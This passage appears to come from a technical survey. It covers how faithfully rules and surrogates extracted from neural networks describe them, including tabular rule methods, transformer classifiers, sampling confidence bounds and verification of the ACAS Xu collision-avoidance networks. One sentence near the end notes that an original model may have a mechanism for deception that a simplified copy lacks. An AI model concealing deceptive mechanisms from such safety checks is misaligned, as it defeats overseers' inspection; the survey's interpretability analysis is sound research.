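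An extracted policy can match a network's actions closely and still control the system differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a network balanced a pole almost vertically with smooth forces. The decision tree that imitated it could use only a few fixed forces. Its forces rose and fell with the network's across recorded states, but when the tree controlled the cart, it switched rapidly between the fixed forces and the pole rocked between two angles. Linear formulas like ORCAID's should reduce this problem within a region, though the action can still jump at the border between regions.

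A policy with high returns can also fail in rare cases. Bastani and colleagues trained a network to play a simplified Pong and used VIPER to extract a 31-node tree from it. Both had a perfect average score over 50 games. An automated search through all the permitted starting states then found one from which the tree could lose. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The network did not fail in that case. Bastani and colleagues then added one node to the tree and proved that it would never lose.

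A proof about the tree is enough if the tree replaces the network as the controller, an option that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also suggest for their rules. If the network stays in control, an engineer needs to check the network itself over the whole operating region, as in the aircraft collision avoidance checks described later.

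## Tabular classifiers: global rules built from explanations of single predictions

Many tools explain a classifier one prediction at a time, for example by showing which facts about a loan applicant led a network to refuse the loan. On tabular data, where each input is a row of named values such as income and age, several methods generalise these explanations into rules for the whole network. A rule that explains the prediction for one applicant may also apply to a second applicant, for whom another rule gives the opposite answer. Most of the methods below settle such conflicts by choosing one of the rules. Only one searches the network's answers for inputs where a rule is wrong.

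### Two anchors that disagree

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) introduced a popular kind of explanatory rule in *Anchors*. An anchor is a short condition that the explained input satisfies and that should be enough to fix the network's answer, whatever the other features are. To test a condition $A$ for an input $x$, the method generates perturbed inputs $z$ that satisfy $A$ and estimates how often the network $f$ gives them the same class:

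$$\text{precision}(A) = \Pr[f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A].$$

The user sets a threshold for this precision, such as 0.9. In *CFIRE*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) describe the search as starting from an empty condition and adding the most precise test at each step. The search aims for a condition that covers as many inputs as possible while meeting the threshold.

Two anchors that meet the threshold can still contradict each other. Suppose a network refuses every applicant with a recent default. It refuses the other applicants if their income is in the lower half and their savings are outside the top 5%, and it approves everyone else. The perturbed inputs vary income, savings and defaults independently, and 8% of them have a default. Two possible anchors are:

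- if income is in the lower half, refuse (precision 95.4%);
- if savings are in the top 5%, approve (precision 92%).

The first anchor is wrong for low earners with high savings and no default, who make up 0.92 × 0.05 = 4.6% of its region. The second is wrong for the 8% with a default. The anchors conflict for applicants with a low income and high savings. The network approves 92% of these applicants, so the second anchor is usually right for them, despite its lower precision.

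High precision does limit the size of the conflict. Suppose two anchors for different classes cover equal shares of the perturbed inputs, and each is right at least 90% of the time. At least one of them is wrong on every input they share, so the shared inputs can make up at most 20% of either region. But this limit applies only if both precisions refer to the same distribution of inputs, and real applicants may be distributed differently. (The precisions are also estimates from finite samples.)

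The simplest way to build a global description is to select several anchors. As Müller and colleagues describe it, the user chooses a number k, and the method picks k of the most precise anchors, each of which covers at least one example that the others don't. This procedure doesn't remove conflicts, and if k is too small, some classes may have no rule at all.

### From explanations to boxes

Müller and colleagues' own method, CFIRE, starts from explanations that score each feature's contribution to a prediction. It handles each class separately:

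1. Collect the example inputs to which the network gives this class.
2. Run a local explainer, such as LIME or SHAP, on each example. Keep the features that account for more than 1% of the total score.
3. Find sets of features that recur together in the explanations of at least 1% of these examples.
4. For each set, draw the smallest box, on those features only, around the examples whose explanations contain the set. If the box also contains examples of other classes, use a decision tree to split it into smaller boxes. Allow a few errors to keep the tree simple.
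5. Select boxes greedily to cover the class's examples with as few as possible, and join them with "or" into one formula.

CFIRE does this with three explainers (LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients) and keeps the set of formulas that best matches the network on the examples.

Step 3 uses only "closed" feature sets, where adding any other feature would lose at least one supporting example. If every explanation that includes income and age also includes savings, CFIRE uses all three features. In Müller and colleagues' small illustration, with five features and six explanations, 19 sets recur often enough but only 7 are closed. Closed sets also have more features, which makes the boxes tighter. An earlier method, CEGA, limits its sets to three features by default, and Müller and colleagues attribute its low accuracy to the resulting broad boxes.

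The CFIRE paper also states that the method does not extrapolate beyond observed subspaces. This is true only for the features that a box constrains. A box that constrains only income includes every age and every level of savings, even in combinations that none of the examples had.

Müller and colleagues call a formula consistent if it covers all the examples of its class and no others, which is perfect fidelity on the examples. Finding the shortest such formulas is NP-complete, so CFIRE selects boxes greedily and accepts some errors. The problem doesn't require the formulas for different classes to be disjoint, so they can overlap on inputs outside the examples.

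### Donors with two answers or none

Müller and colleagues give formulas for a network that predicts whether someone will donate blood. The table shows the formulas based on two of the explainers. "Amount" is the total amount of blood the person has donated, and the other variables are the months since their last and first donations.

| Explainer | Formula for "no donation" | Formula for "donation" |
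|---|---|---|
| LIME | amount 250 to 4,250 | last donation 1 to 4 months ago, and amount 1,250 to 8,500 |
| Integrated gradients | last donation 0 to 23 months ago, and first donation 2 to 98 months ago | amount 4,625 to 8,500 |

With the LIME version, someone who gave three months ago and has given 2,000 in total matches both formulas. CFIRE then uses the class whose matching box has the highest accuracy, which resolves the conflict but doesn't ensure that the chosen class is correct. In the loan example, the same policy would wrongly refuse most applicants in the overlap, because the more precise anchor was usually wrong there.

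A donor who last gave ten months ago and has given 5,000 in total matches neither LIME formula, and Müller and colleagues don't specify an answer for such an input.

If the same donor first gave 50 months ago, both of the integrated-gradients formulas apply. So for one network and one donor, changing the explainer turns a gap into a conflict. The overall scores give no hint of this. The two versions have almost the same F1 score, 0.899 and 0.895. (Müller and colleagues print the LIME formulas a second time with an F1 score of 0.835, so at least one of these figures may be a mistake.)

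### How well the formulas match the network

The evaluation covered 700 networks, 50 for each of 14 data sets. Precision here is the share of matched test inputs for which the rules give the network's class. F1 also accounts for inputs that no rule matches. The table shows the average F1, precision and number of boxes or anchors on six of the data sets. Müller and colleagues limited ordinary Anchors to the number of boxes that CFIRE used, and also tested it without a limit. CEGA handles only two classes.

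| Data set (classes) | CFIRE | Anchors, limited | Anchors, unlimited | CEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation (2) | 0.93 / 0.94 / 4 | 0.71 / 0.81 / 4 | 0.90 / 0.90 / 6 | 0.09 / 0.54 / 2 |
| Home equity credit (2) | 0.86 / 0.89 / 14 | 0.56 / 0.80 / 14 | 0.89 / 0.89 / 68 | 0.20 / 0.76 / 4 |
| Spam (2) | 0.87 / 0.90 / 9 | 0.45 / 0.70 / 9 | 0.76 / 0.76 / 22 | 0.29 / 0.85 / 8 |
| Wine (3) | 0.66 / 0.85 / 4 | 0.50 / 0.88 / 4 | 0.87 / 0.95 / 10 | – |
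| Vehicle shapes (4) | 0.55 / 0.61 / 19 | 0.57 / 0.72 / 19 | 0.61 / 0.70 / 37 | – |
| Dry beans (7) | 0.91 / 0.93 / 35 | 0.80 / 0.86 / 35 | 0.87 / 0.87 / 64 | – |

CFIRE had a higher F1 than limited Anchors on 13 of the 14 data sets. Unlimited Anchors beat CFIRE on eight, but used more rules, nearly five times as many on the credit data. CFIRE was also much faster, taking about three minutes on average to extract rules from the spam data, compared with two hours for Anchors.

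Müller and colleagues don't tabulate coverage, though they say it could be better with more than two classes. If F1 counts an unmatched input as a miss, coverage, or the share of inputs matched, is $F/(2P - F)$, where $F$ is the F1 score and $P$ is the precision. This gives about 93% for CFIRE on the credit data and 63% on the wine data. These figures are rough because F1 may be an average over classes and each score is an average over 50 networks.

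The paper reports that CFIRE's formulas were "complete" for all but 13 of the 700 networks, while limited Anchors' rules were incomplete for 564. To count as complete, a set of rules needs only a rule for every class and an overall precision better than chance. All 50 sets of wine formulas meet this standard, though they may leave more than a third of the inputs unmatched.

The paper also doesn't report how often an input matched formulas for different classes, so we don't know how many errors came from these conflicts or how often the tie-break gave the network's answer.

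### Measured overlap in rules from tree ensembles

*RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) does measure overlap, but its rules are extracted from tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, rather than from neural networks. The rules form an ordered list, and the first rule that matches an input determines the prediction. RCProb extends an earlier method, RuleCOSI+, and attaches less extreme probabilities to the rules.

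On average over 23 data sets, a test input that matched any rule matched several:

| Ensemble | Method | Rules in the list | Rules matched per covered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | RuleCOSI+ | 34.8 | 4.28 |
| Random forest | RCProb | 19.0 | 5.18 |
| Gradient boosting | RuleCOSI+ | 24.7 | 3.16 |
| Gradient boosting | RCProb | 13.5 | 3.38 |

For random forests, about a quarter of RCProb's rules matched some test inputs but were never the first rule to match any of them. A reader of the list would have to understand these rules even though they decided none of the test cases.

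The counts include rules that agree, so they don't measure how common conflicts are. Obregon's printed example, which predicts whether freezing a wart will succeed, contains two RuleCOSI+ rules that can conflict. One predicts failure if the patient waited more than 8.125 months and the wart's area is at most 15 square millimetres. The other predicts success if the patient is 16.5 or younger. Each prediction has a stated probability of 1.000. Both rules apply to a 12-year-old who waited ten months with a wart of 10 square millimetres, and the list predicts failure only because the failure rule comes first.

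RCProb's list for the same training data has four rules besides its default. They also overlap, but only when they predict the same outcome, and together they cover every possible patient. This list predicts success for the 12-year-old.

The two conflicting rules were correct for every training patient they matched. The first matched eight patients, whose treatments all failed, and the second matched twelve, whose treatments all succeeded. No training patient can have matched both, so the rules conflict only for patients outside the training data.

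### Why a sample allows incompatible explanations

Amgoud and colleagues (see the first section) explain why this can happen to any explainer that uses only a sample. Suppose inputs have two binary features, and the sample contains (0,0), of class 0, and (1,1), of class 1. On this sample, "the first feature is 0" is a sufficient reason for class 0, and "the second feature is 1" is one for class 1. Both conditions hold for the input (0,1), which isn't in the sample.

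To avoid this, explanations must satisfy the coherence property from the first section, so that reasons for different classes never apply to the same input. CFIRE doesn't impose this condition, because it builds each class's formula separately. Amgoud and colleagues describe explainers that meet it and still explain every sampled input.

One of them, the irrefutable explainer, keeps a reason only if it is incompatible with every sample-based reason for another class. In the example, this removes every reason that mentions only one feature and leaves the full descriptions "both features are 0" and "both features are 1". The reasons no longer conflict, but half of the input space has no rule.

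Another is the surrogate explainer, which uses a second classifier that agrees with the network on the sample. It gives reasons that are sound for this second classifier over the whole feature space. These reasons can't conflict, because they all describe the same function, but they can still be false of the network. For example, suppose there are two binary features, and the surrogate's class always equals the first while the network's class always equals the second. The surrogate's two rules cover all four inputs, but both are false of the network, and together they are wrong on (0,1) and (1,0).

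### Cutting, ranking and intersecting rules

*GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) merges local rules step by step, changing the rules themselves. It joins rules that agree into more general ones and trims conflicting rules so that they no longer overlap. As with the enclosures in the first section, a more general rule may cover inputs where it is false.

Cutting a rule to remove a conflict corrects the error only if the rule that keeps the disputed inputs is right about them. In the loan example, we could cut the approval rule to "if savings are in the top 5% and income is in the upper half, approve". This removes the conflict, but the refusal rule is still wrong about the same applicants. Both precisions stay at 92% and 95.4%, so we can't tell from them that we cut the wrong rule. If we instead cut the refusal rule to "if income is in the lower half and savings are outside the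 top 5%, refuse", it becomes sound, though the approval rule is still wrong for applicants with a recent default.

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, combine rules that predict a network's explanations rather than its class. Each rule predicts a range for a word's SHAP score. For example, after seeing a score of 0.48 for "memorable" in a film review, someone might guess that all words more positive than "memorable" score between 0.48 and 1, but only 3.1% of them do. The range has to start at −0.01 to cover about 90% of them, which makes it almost useless.

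If two rules apply to the same word, ExSum offers two ways to combine them. The precedence mode uses the range from the higher-ranked rule and ignores the other. The intersection mode keeps only the values that both rules allow. For example, if verbs should score from −0.4 to 0.4 and strongly positive words from 0.3 to 1, then under intersection a strongly positive verb should score from 0.3 to 0.4.

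If both rules are sound, their intersection is too, but intersecting them can't correct a false rule. If each rule is right for 90% of the words they share, the intersection may be right for only 80%. One advantage is that incompatible ranges have an empty intersection, which makes the conflict obvious. In their case studies, however, Zhou and colleagues never preferred intersection. They recommend a lowest-ranked rule that applies to every remaining word, which raises coverage to 100% but may not be accurate.

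Another option is to describe only one class, as Chen, Cui and colleagues (2024) do for rare classes, such as patients whom a model diagnoses with diabetes, in *Enabling Regional Explainability by Automatic and Model-agnostic Rule Extraction*. Like CFIRE, their method can look for features that are often important together. It then searches for conditions under which the chosen class is as common as possible, subject to a minimum number of matching examples. Since all the rules are about the same class, they don't contradict each other, but they can still be wrong for some of the inputs they cover. They can also conflict with rules extracted the same way for other classes if the sets are combined.

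### Narrowing a rule until no counterexample remains

Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, use rules to explain unfavourable decisions, such as a refused loan. They want every rule to be "globally consistent", their term for sound, and they look for inputs that make a rule false.

Their method relies on counterfactuals, which are changed versions of an input that get the favourable answer. A sound rule for refusal can't apply to any approved input. So for every counterfactual, the rule must include at least one test that the counterfactual fails. Geng and colleagues use this to repair a rule:

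1. Start with a candidate rule that is true of the refused applicant.
2. Keep the features in the rule fixed and search for changes to the other features that would lead to approval.
3. If the search finds a counterfactual, add tests on the features it changed, using the applicant's own values as the limits.
4. Repeat until the search finds no more counterfactuals.

Suppose a loan applicant has an income at the 30th percentile, savings at the 40th percentile and no recent default. The candidate rule is "if income is at or below the 30th percentile, refuse". The loan network approves the same applicant when savings are raised to the 97th percentile, so the method adds "and savings are at or below the 40th percentile", which makes the rule sound. Unlike a tie-break, adding this condition corrects the rule itself, and two rules corrected this way can't conflict.

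The corrected rule applies to 12% of the perturbed inputs, compared with 30% for the candidate rule. A sound refusal rule could have covered 47.5% by including everyone whose income is in the lower half and whose savings are outside the top 5%. The method misses this wider rule because it uses the applicant's own values as limits. Describing the whole network this way could therefore take many narrow rules, and Geng and colleagues focus on explaining single decisions.

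Geng and colleagues report that about 87% of the rules from Anchors were not globally consistent. A single counterexample is enough to fail this test, so Anchors may still have met its precision target. Another method checked its rules only against a database, and 97.4% of them failed on one data set. Geng and colleagues say that both of their counterfactual-based algorithms always produced globally consistent rules.

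That claim depends on how thorough the search is. Inputs in the Yelp data have 34 features, and a typical explanation uses 10. If each feature has N possible values, checking every input that matches a rule with 10 fixed features takes N²⁴ runs of the classifier. Practical counterfactual systems try only some of the values, so a rule may be unsound even if they find no counterexample.

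## Transformers: agreement on samples and beyond them

Searching for counterexamples, as Geng and colleagues do, gets harder as inputs get larger, and is especially hard for text. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, reads a sequence of tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. Even a toy language has far too many inputs to check. With 20 types of bracket, there are more than 10²⁶ correctly balanced strings of 30 brackets, whereas the largest input space that Lal and Mithal converted to rules had 108,864 inputs.

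In practice, researchers test a transformer's extracted rules on a sample of texts. A large random sample can put a firm limit on how often the rules and the network disagree on average. But it provides weak evidence about rare kinds of text, and the limit no longer holds for texts from a different source.

### Rules built from a classifier's hidden states

In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) extracted compact rules from small language models that they had fine-tuned to classify text. Their main experiments used a 0.8-billion-parameter model and six two-class tasks, such as separating spam from ordinary SMS messages.

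The variables in the rules come from inside the classifier. At every token, each layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. A tool called the Jacobian lens converts a hidden state into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary, which roughly estimates the words that the state would lead the model to output. J-Miner uses it as follows:

1. At every token of the text, in each of ten layers, take the three words with the highest scores. Leave out words from the prompt and the names of the classes.
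2. Treat each word as a yes-or-no variable. For example, "hate" is on if it is among the top three at any token in any of the ten layers.
3. Discard words that are on in fewer than 3% of texts. Rank the rest by how much their frequency differs between the classifier's two predicted classes, and keep the top 16.
4. Fit a rule that predicts the classifier's answer from these variables.

A variable can be on even if its word is missing from the text. For "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variables for "amazing" and "worse" are both on. On average, the word appears in the text in only 9.8% of the cases where its variable is on.

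One type of rule joins up to five variables with "and", "or" and "not". The other, which had higher fidelity on all six tasks, is a scorecard. It adds up a weight $w_j$ for each variable that is on:

$$z = b + \sum_{j=1}^{16} w_j c_j,$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if variable $j$ is on and 0 otherwise. The rule chooses one class if $z$ is positive and the other if it isn't.

Each combination of the 16 variables is a region, so there are 2¹⁶ (65,536) possible regions. The scorecard gives exactly one answer for each, which rules out conflicts and gaps. It can still be wrong, because the classifier may give different answers to two texts with the same combination. As with Aletheia's merged regions, a reader has to run the original network to find a text's region.

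Gao and colleagues measured fidelity by fixing the variables and the rule, then counting how often the rule gave the classifier's answer on held-out texts. For comparison, they built scorecards from 16 words that appear in the texts. The last column shows how many of the classifier's mistakes the J-Miner rule reproduced.

| Task | Test texts | Fidelity, J-Miner | Fidelity, literal words | Mistakes reproduced |
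|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 300 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 3 of 6 |
| Formality | 600 | 95.3% | 78.7% | 24 of 31 |
| Toxic comments | 600 | 90.5% | 61.0% | 62 of 87 |
| IMDB film reviews | 600 | 89.5% | 69.8% | 21 of 33 |
| Sentiment | 600 | 84.3% | 62.3% | 39 of 57 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 600 | 75.0% | 66.3% | 37 of 67 |

Three tasks reach 90% with 16 variables. IMDB reaches 90.2% with 32, a gain of four reviews out of 600. Sarcasm is harder to compress and reaches only 82.8% even with 64 variables.

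All the test texts came from the same public data sets as the training texts. Gao and colleagues report no tests on other kinds of text, and they describe the rules as "distribution-bounded". Each test set also contains equal numbers of texts from the two classes, which is unlikely in a real inbox.

### What a random sample can prove

Suppose the rules and the network disagree on a share $p$ of the texts that people send, and the test texts are independent random draws from the same stream. The chance of seeing no disagreement is $1-p$ for one text and $(1-p)^n$ for $n$ texts. If that chance is below 5% for some value of $p$, a test with no disagreements is good evidence that the true rate is lower. The 95% upper limit is therefore the solution of

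$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{which is}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the rules match the network on every one of 3,000 texts, we can say with 95% confidence that they disagree on less than 0.1% of the stream.

If the test finds disagreements, the limit is the value of $p$ at which the chance of finding that many or fewer is 5%. The SMS rule disagreed with the classifier on 5 of 300 messages, which gives a limit of about 3.5%. The toxicity rule disagreed on 57 of 600 comments, which gives about 12%. Three tasks scored above 90%, but the samples support a true fidelity above 90% with 95% confidence only for SMS and formality.

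These limits apply to the average over the whole stream. Suppose one region accounts for 0.1% of texts, and 3 of the 3,000 test texts fall in it. If the rules match the network on all three, the limit on disagreement in that region is $1 - 0.05^{1/3}$, or about 63%. (The shortcut 3/n, which would give 100%, is inaccurate for samples this small.) Rules that disagreed with the network on half the region's texts would still have a one in eight chance of matching it on all three. These disagreements would add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall disagreement rate.

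J-Miner's regions are much more thinly sampled than this. A test set of 600 texts can cover at most 600 of the 65,536 combinations, less than 1%. Many combinations may never occur in real text, but the measured fidelity provides no direct evidence about those that do occur and are missing from the test set.

### Sampling each region separately

An analyst can avoid this problem by deciding in advance how many texts to test in each region. Suppose the same budget of 3,000 texts is split evenly across ten regions, so each gets 300. If the rules match the network on all 300 texts in a region, the limit for that region is 1%.

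However, reporting the worst region requires all ten limits to hold at once, and each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. Allowing each region only a tenth of that chance, or 0.5%, corrects for this. The limit in every region becomes $1 - 0.005^{1/300}$, or about 1.75%. For the rare region, this is down from 63%, with no extra tests.

The worst region's limit also covers changes in how common the regions are. If region $r$ accounts for a share $w_r$ of texts and has disagreement rate $p_r$, the overall rate is

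$$p = \sum_r w_r\,p_r,$$

which is a weighted average and so can't exceed the largest $p_r$. If no region's rate is above 1.75%, the overall rate stays at or below 1.75% for any mix of the ten regions, as long as the texts within each region don't change.

However, 1.75% is a much weaker limit on the average than the 0.1% from a purely random sample, so it makes sense to take both kinds of sample and report the worst region alongside the average.

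Sampling rare regions can also take a lot of work. To find 300 texts in a region that accounts for 0.1% of the stream, an analyst would need about 300,000 random texts and, for J-Miner, would have to run the classifier on all of them. Writing or generating texts for the region takes less work, but the limit would then apply to those texts, which may differ from what people send.

It also matters how the analyst divides up the texts. Across the six tasks, J-Miner's rules matched the classifier on about 90% of the texts it classified correctly but on only 66.2% of the 281 it got wrong. Someone looking for the classifier's faults would care most about those 281 texts. (Nobody can pick them out without knowing the right answers, so they can't serve as a region for new texts.)

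### Exceptions that samples rarely contain

Rules that describe a transformer's internal activity can also have rare exceptions. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model whose attention heads let each position in a text draw information from earlier positions. The researchers broke each head's output into "features", which are recurring patterns of activity, and looked for rules that predict when a feature is active.

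Their basic rule is a skip-gram, under which a feature is active when one token follows another at any distance. For example, one feature is active when "then" comes somewhere after "If". They describe a feature by joining up to thousands of these rules with "or", though around 100 are enough to describe most features well.

A second type, the absence rule, describes what suppresses a feature. One feature is usually active at "com" after "://", as in a web address. But if "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://", which suppresses the feature. The skip-gram rule is false for these texts, and joining it to other rules with "or" can't correct it. When promoting and suppressing tokens both appear, the result can depend on how many of each appear, which requires a third type, the counting rule.

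Friedman and colleagues found that between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained a suppressing feature. They confirmed the effect by adding a suppressing word to the start of texts, and the activation fell further with each copy. (Their figures for how many features have an absence rule range from over a fourth, in the abstract, to a majority of skip-gram features, in the results.)

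People usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Those texts rarely contain the word that suppresses it, so the exception is easy to miss. The paper's test of skip-gram rules has a similar weakness. It compares the 100 texts that activate a feature most strongly with 100 that don't activate it at all, which leaves out texts where a distracting word only weakens the feature's activation.

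### When the texts change

A confidence limit no longer applies when the input distribution changes, because $p$ is a share of one particular stream of texts. Suppose a rule is wrong on every message in Welsh, and Welsh makes up 0.02% of the stream. A random sample of 3,000 messages has a 55% chance of containing no Welsh, so the rule could easily pass with a limit of 0.1%. If the operator launches the service in Wales and half the messages are in Welsh, the rule will be wrong at least half the time.

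A modest change in the distribution of texts raises the disagreement rate less. If no text becomes more than ten times as likely as before, the rate can grow at most tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. This limit doesn't apply to texts that could never have appeared in the original stream.

An earlier study, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023), shows this happening in transformers. It simplified attention heads and compared the resulting models with the originals. An attention head computes two lists of numbers for each position, a query and a key, and each position draws mostly on the earlier positions whose keys best match its query. The study simplified these lists either by keeping only the few directions in which they varied most across 1,000 training sequences or by replacing each list with the nearest of a small number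 of typical ones.

They first trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The task was to predict a closing bracket whose opening partner was at least ten positions earlier. They then tested three kinds of string, with 20,000 strings in each test set:

- **Familiar patterns:** the order of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, but with different bracket types.
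- **New patterns:** the order had not appeared in training. There were separate sets for short and long strings.
- **Deeper nesting:** the brackets went deeper than in training.

The original models were almost perfect on new patterns and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting. Cutting the keys and queries from 32 dimensions to 4 produced simplified models that made the same predictions as the originals nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns, their predictions diverged considerably from the originals'. Even perfect agreement on all 20,000 familiar strings would have shown only that the models disagreed on less than 0.015% of strings of that kind.

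The simplified models seem to have preserved whether a bracket's depth was odd or even but lost some detail about the exact depth. The remaining information was usually enough for familiar patterns.

A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. In another test, Friedman and colleagues made each position attend only to its single best match. This version agreed with the original on both familiar and new patterns but diverged on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate.

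The researchers also trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time and compared predictions only on characters that the original model predicted correctly. Simplifying a head that appears to copy words from earlier in the function had the largest effect. The simplified model matched the original's predictions for repeated words 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages.

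Agreement stayed about the same on some kinds of new data: Java functions with deeper nesting, and simple commands that used a familiar verb in new combinations. We therefore can't assume in advance whether a simplified model will work on new data. The models were small, and each experiment simplified only one component.

In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in tools that people use on larger models to rewrite hidden states as combinations of entries from a learned dictionary. In a small test network, the reconstruction error grew steadily as they moved the inputs further from the training data.

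To correct this, they realign the dictionary using about 2,000 hidden states from the new data. They tested the method on GPT-2 with prompts designed to induce false statements. Replacing hidden activations with their reconstruction changed the model's prediction loss by 0.047 before realignment and by 0.001 after it. Realignment needs little data, but the data must come from the new text, so someone has to notice the change first.

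### Matching answers without matching the reasons

Even on familiar inputs, a surrogate can match a network closely and still miss what makes the network better than a simple model, as Eshbaugh's surrogate for insurance costs did in the first section. This is possible because the surrogate doesn't explain 8% of the variance in the network's predictions, and the network doesn't explain 13% of the variance in real costs. If the predictions and the real costs vary by about the same amount, the surrogate's R² on real costs could be anywhere from 0.59, if the two errors reinforce each other, to 0.99, if they mostly cancel out, and it was actually 0.67.

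In Eshbaugh's housing experiment, the surrogate's fidelity was nearly the same for middle incomes as for the highest. For middle incomes, its typical error in predicting house prices was 0.199 larger than the network's, but for the highest incomes it was 0.086 smaller because the network's predictions were much worse there.

J-Miner's rules lose some of the classifier's advantage too. On sarcastic headlines, the classifier is 88.8% accurate and the rule 73.8%. In a useful control, Gao and colleagues kept the same 16 variables but fitted the weights to the true labels instead of the classifier's answers. The new rules matched the classifier 88.7% of the time on average, compared with 88.8% for the original rules. Much of the agreement may therefore arise simply because the rules and the classifier are both usually right. (The control isn't fully independent, because the variables still came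 from the classifier.)

Fidelity also doesn't show which variables the classifier uses. On four tasks, three ways of reading variables from the hidden states gave average fidelities of 89.9%, 90.8% and 91.7%. Gao and colleagues also trained a separate small model to predict the 16 variables from the text alone and fed its predictions into the same scorecard. When they trained it also to match the classifier's answers, fidelity rose from 91.1% to 93.3%, but its predictions of the variables got worse overall, and it got all 16 right for only 17.1% of texts.

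A better test is to change the text and see how the classifier responds. For each text, Gao and colleagues found the variable that contributed most to the score and deleted the words where it was on. The classifier's own score moved in the direction the rule predicted 12 percentage points more often, on average, than when they deleted random words. This is some evidence that the variables reflect what the classifier responds to, though the predicted direction was wrong for a quarter to a half of the texts, depending on the task.

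The difference matters when people use a simplified copy to check whether a model is safe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that two networks can produce the same output by different internal algorithms. The original model may therefore have a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in the copy.

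## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving a rule over a whole region

Testing a sample of inputs can bound how often a rule is wrong, but it can't prove that the rule is never wrong. For small networks, a solver sometimes can. It searches for an input that satisfies the rule's condition but violates its conclusion. If it finds one, the rule is false and the input is a counterexample. If it proves that no such input exists, the rule is sound.

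Researchers have proved rules this way about a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. These proofs are much stronger evidence than there was for the F-15 rules. However, the rules that researchers have both extracted and proved automatically cover only a very small part of the operating envelope. Two sound rules about the prototype can also disagree, because it consists of 45 networks.

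### Shrinking intervals until one is empty

Validity interval analysis was an early way to do this. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, gives every unit in the network an interval of permitted values. To test a rule, he sets the input intervals to the rule's condition and the output interval to the opposite of its conclusion. Two passes then shrink the intervals:

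1. **Forward:** find the smallest and largest value that each unit can take, given the intervals in the layer before it.
2. **Backward:** find the smallest and largest value that each unit can take without pushing the next layer outside its intervals.

The two passes repeat, each using linear programming on one layer at a time. If an interval becomes empty, no input can satisfy the rule's condition and violate its conclusion, so the rule is sound.

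The alarm network from the first section shows how this works. To check the rule "if x is from 1.6 to 3, no alarm", we suppose that the output exceeds 0.5 somewhere in that range. The two hidden units output x and x − 1, so their intervals are 1.6 to 3 and 0.6 to 2. The network subtracts twice the second from the first. For the result to exceed 0.5, the first unit must be above 1.7 and the second below 1.25, which narrows x to between 1.7 and 2.25. The next round requires x to be above 1.9 and below 1.875, which is impossible, so the rule is sound.

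The method can also fail to prove a true rule, because it analyses each layer separately and does not track how the units in a layer depend on each other. Suppose four hidden units all output x, for x between 0 and 1, and the network adds two of them and subtracts the other two. The output is always 0, so the rule "the output is below 0.5" is true. But the method treats each unit as free to take any value from 0 to 1 independently, which would allow an output of 0.5 whatever value any one unit took. No unit's interval has to shrink, so the intervals never become empty and the rule stays unproved.

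Thrun tested the method on a network that predicted the position of a robot arm from the angles of its five joints. The rules had to separate safe angles from those that would drive the arm into the table. He picked a random configuration that no rule covered yet, enlarged a box around it for as long as he could prove the rule, and repeated. One rule had only two conditions (an upper limit of 90.5° on the second joint and 27.3° on the third) and covered 17.1% of all configurations.

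| Rules | Share of configurations covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

These shares are volumes of the whole input space, whereas most earlier coverage figures were measured on data sets. All 10,000 rules are sound, so they can't conflict, but 15.6% of the space has no rule. The gaps are mainly near the border between safe and unsafe, where the boxes have to be small. Thrun points out that no finite number of boxes can cover everything, because the border is curved.

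### The collision avoidance networks

ACAS Xu originally used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. That size was a concern on certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained neural networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting prototype. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, and the two aircraft's speeds. The network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and outputs five scores, one for each advisory: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

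Two more measurements determine which network to use. One is the previous advisory, which has five possible values. The other is the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which the designers reduced to nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. Each combination of the two has its own network, which makes 45 networks.

Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argue that such tests can't rule out faults between the tested points, and they built a solver, Reluplex, that can rule them out.

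### How Reluplex searches

Trying every combination of on/off states for 300 units would mean checking 2³⁰⁰ cases, and the problem is NP-complete. Reluplex avoids most of this work by postponing the choice between on and off.

Reluplex represents each ReLU unit by two variables, its weighted sum and its output. It then uses the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to look for values that satisfy the network's equations and the bounds in the query. During the search, a unit's output may temporarily differ from the ReLU of its weighted sum, and Reluplex repairs these mismatches one at a time.

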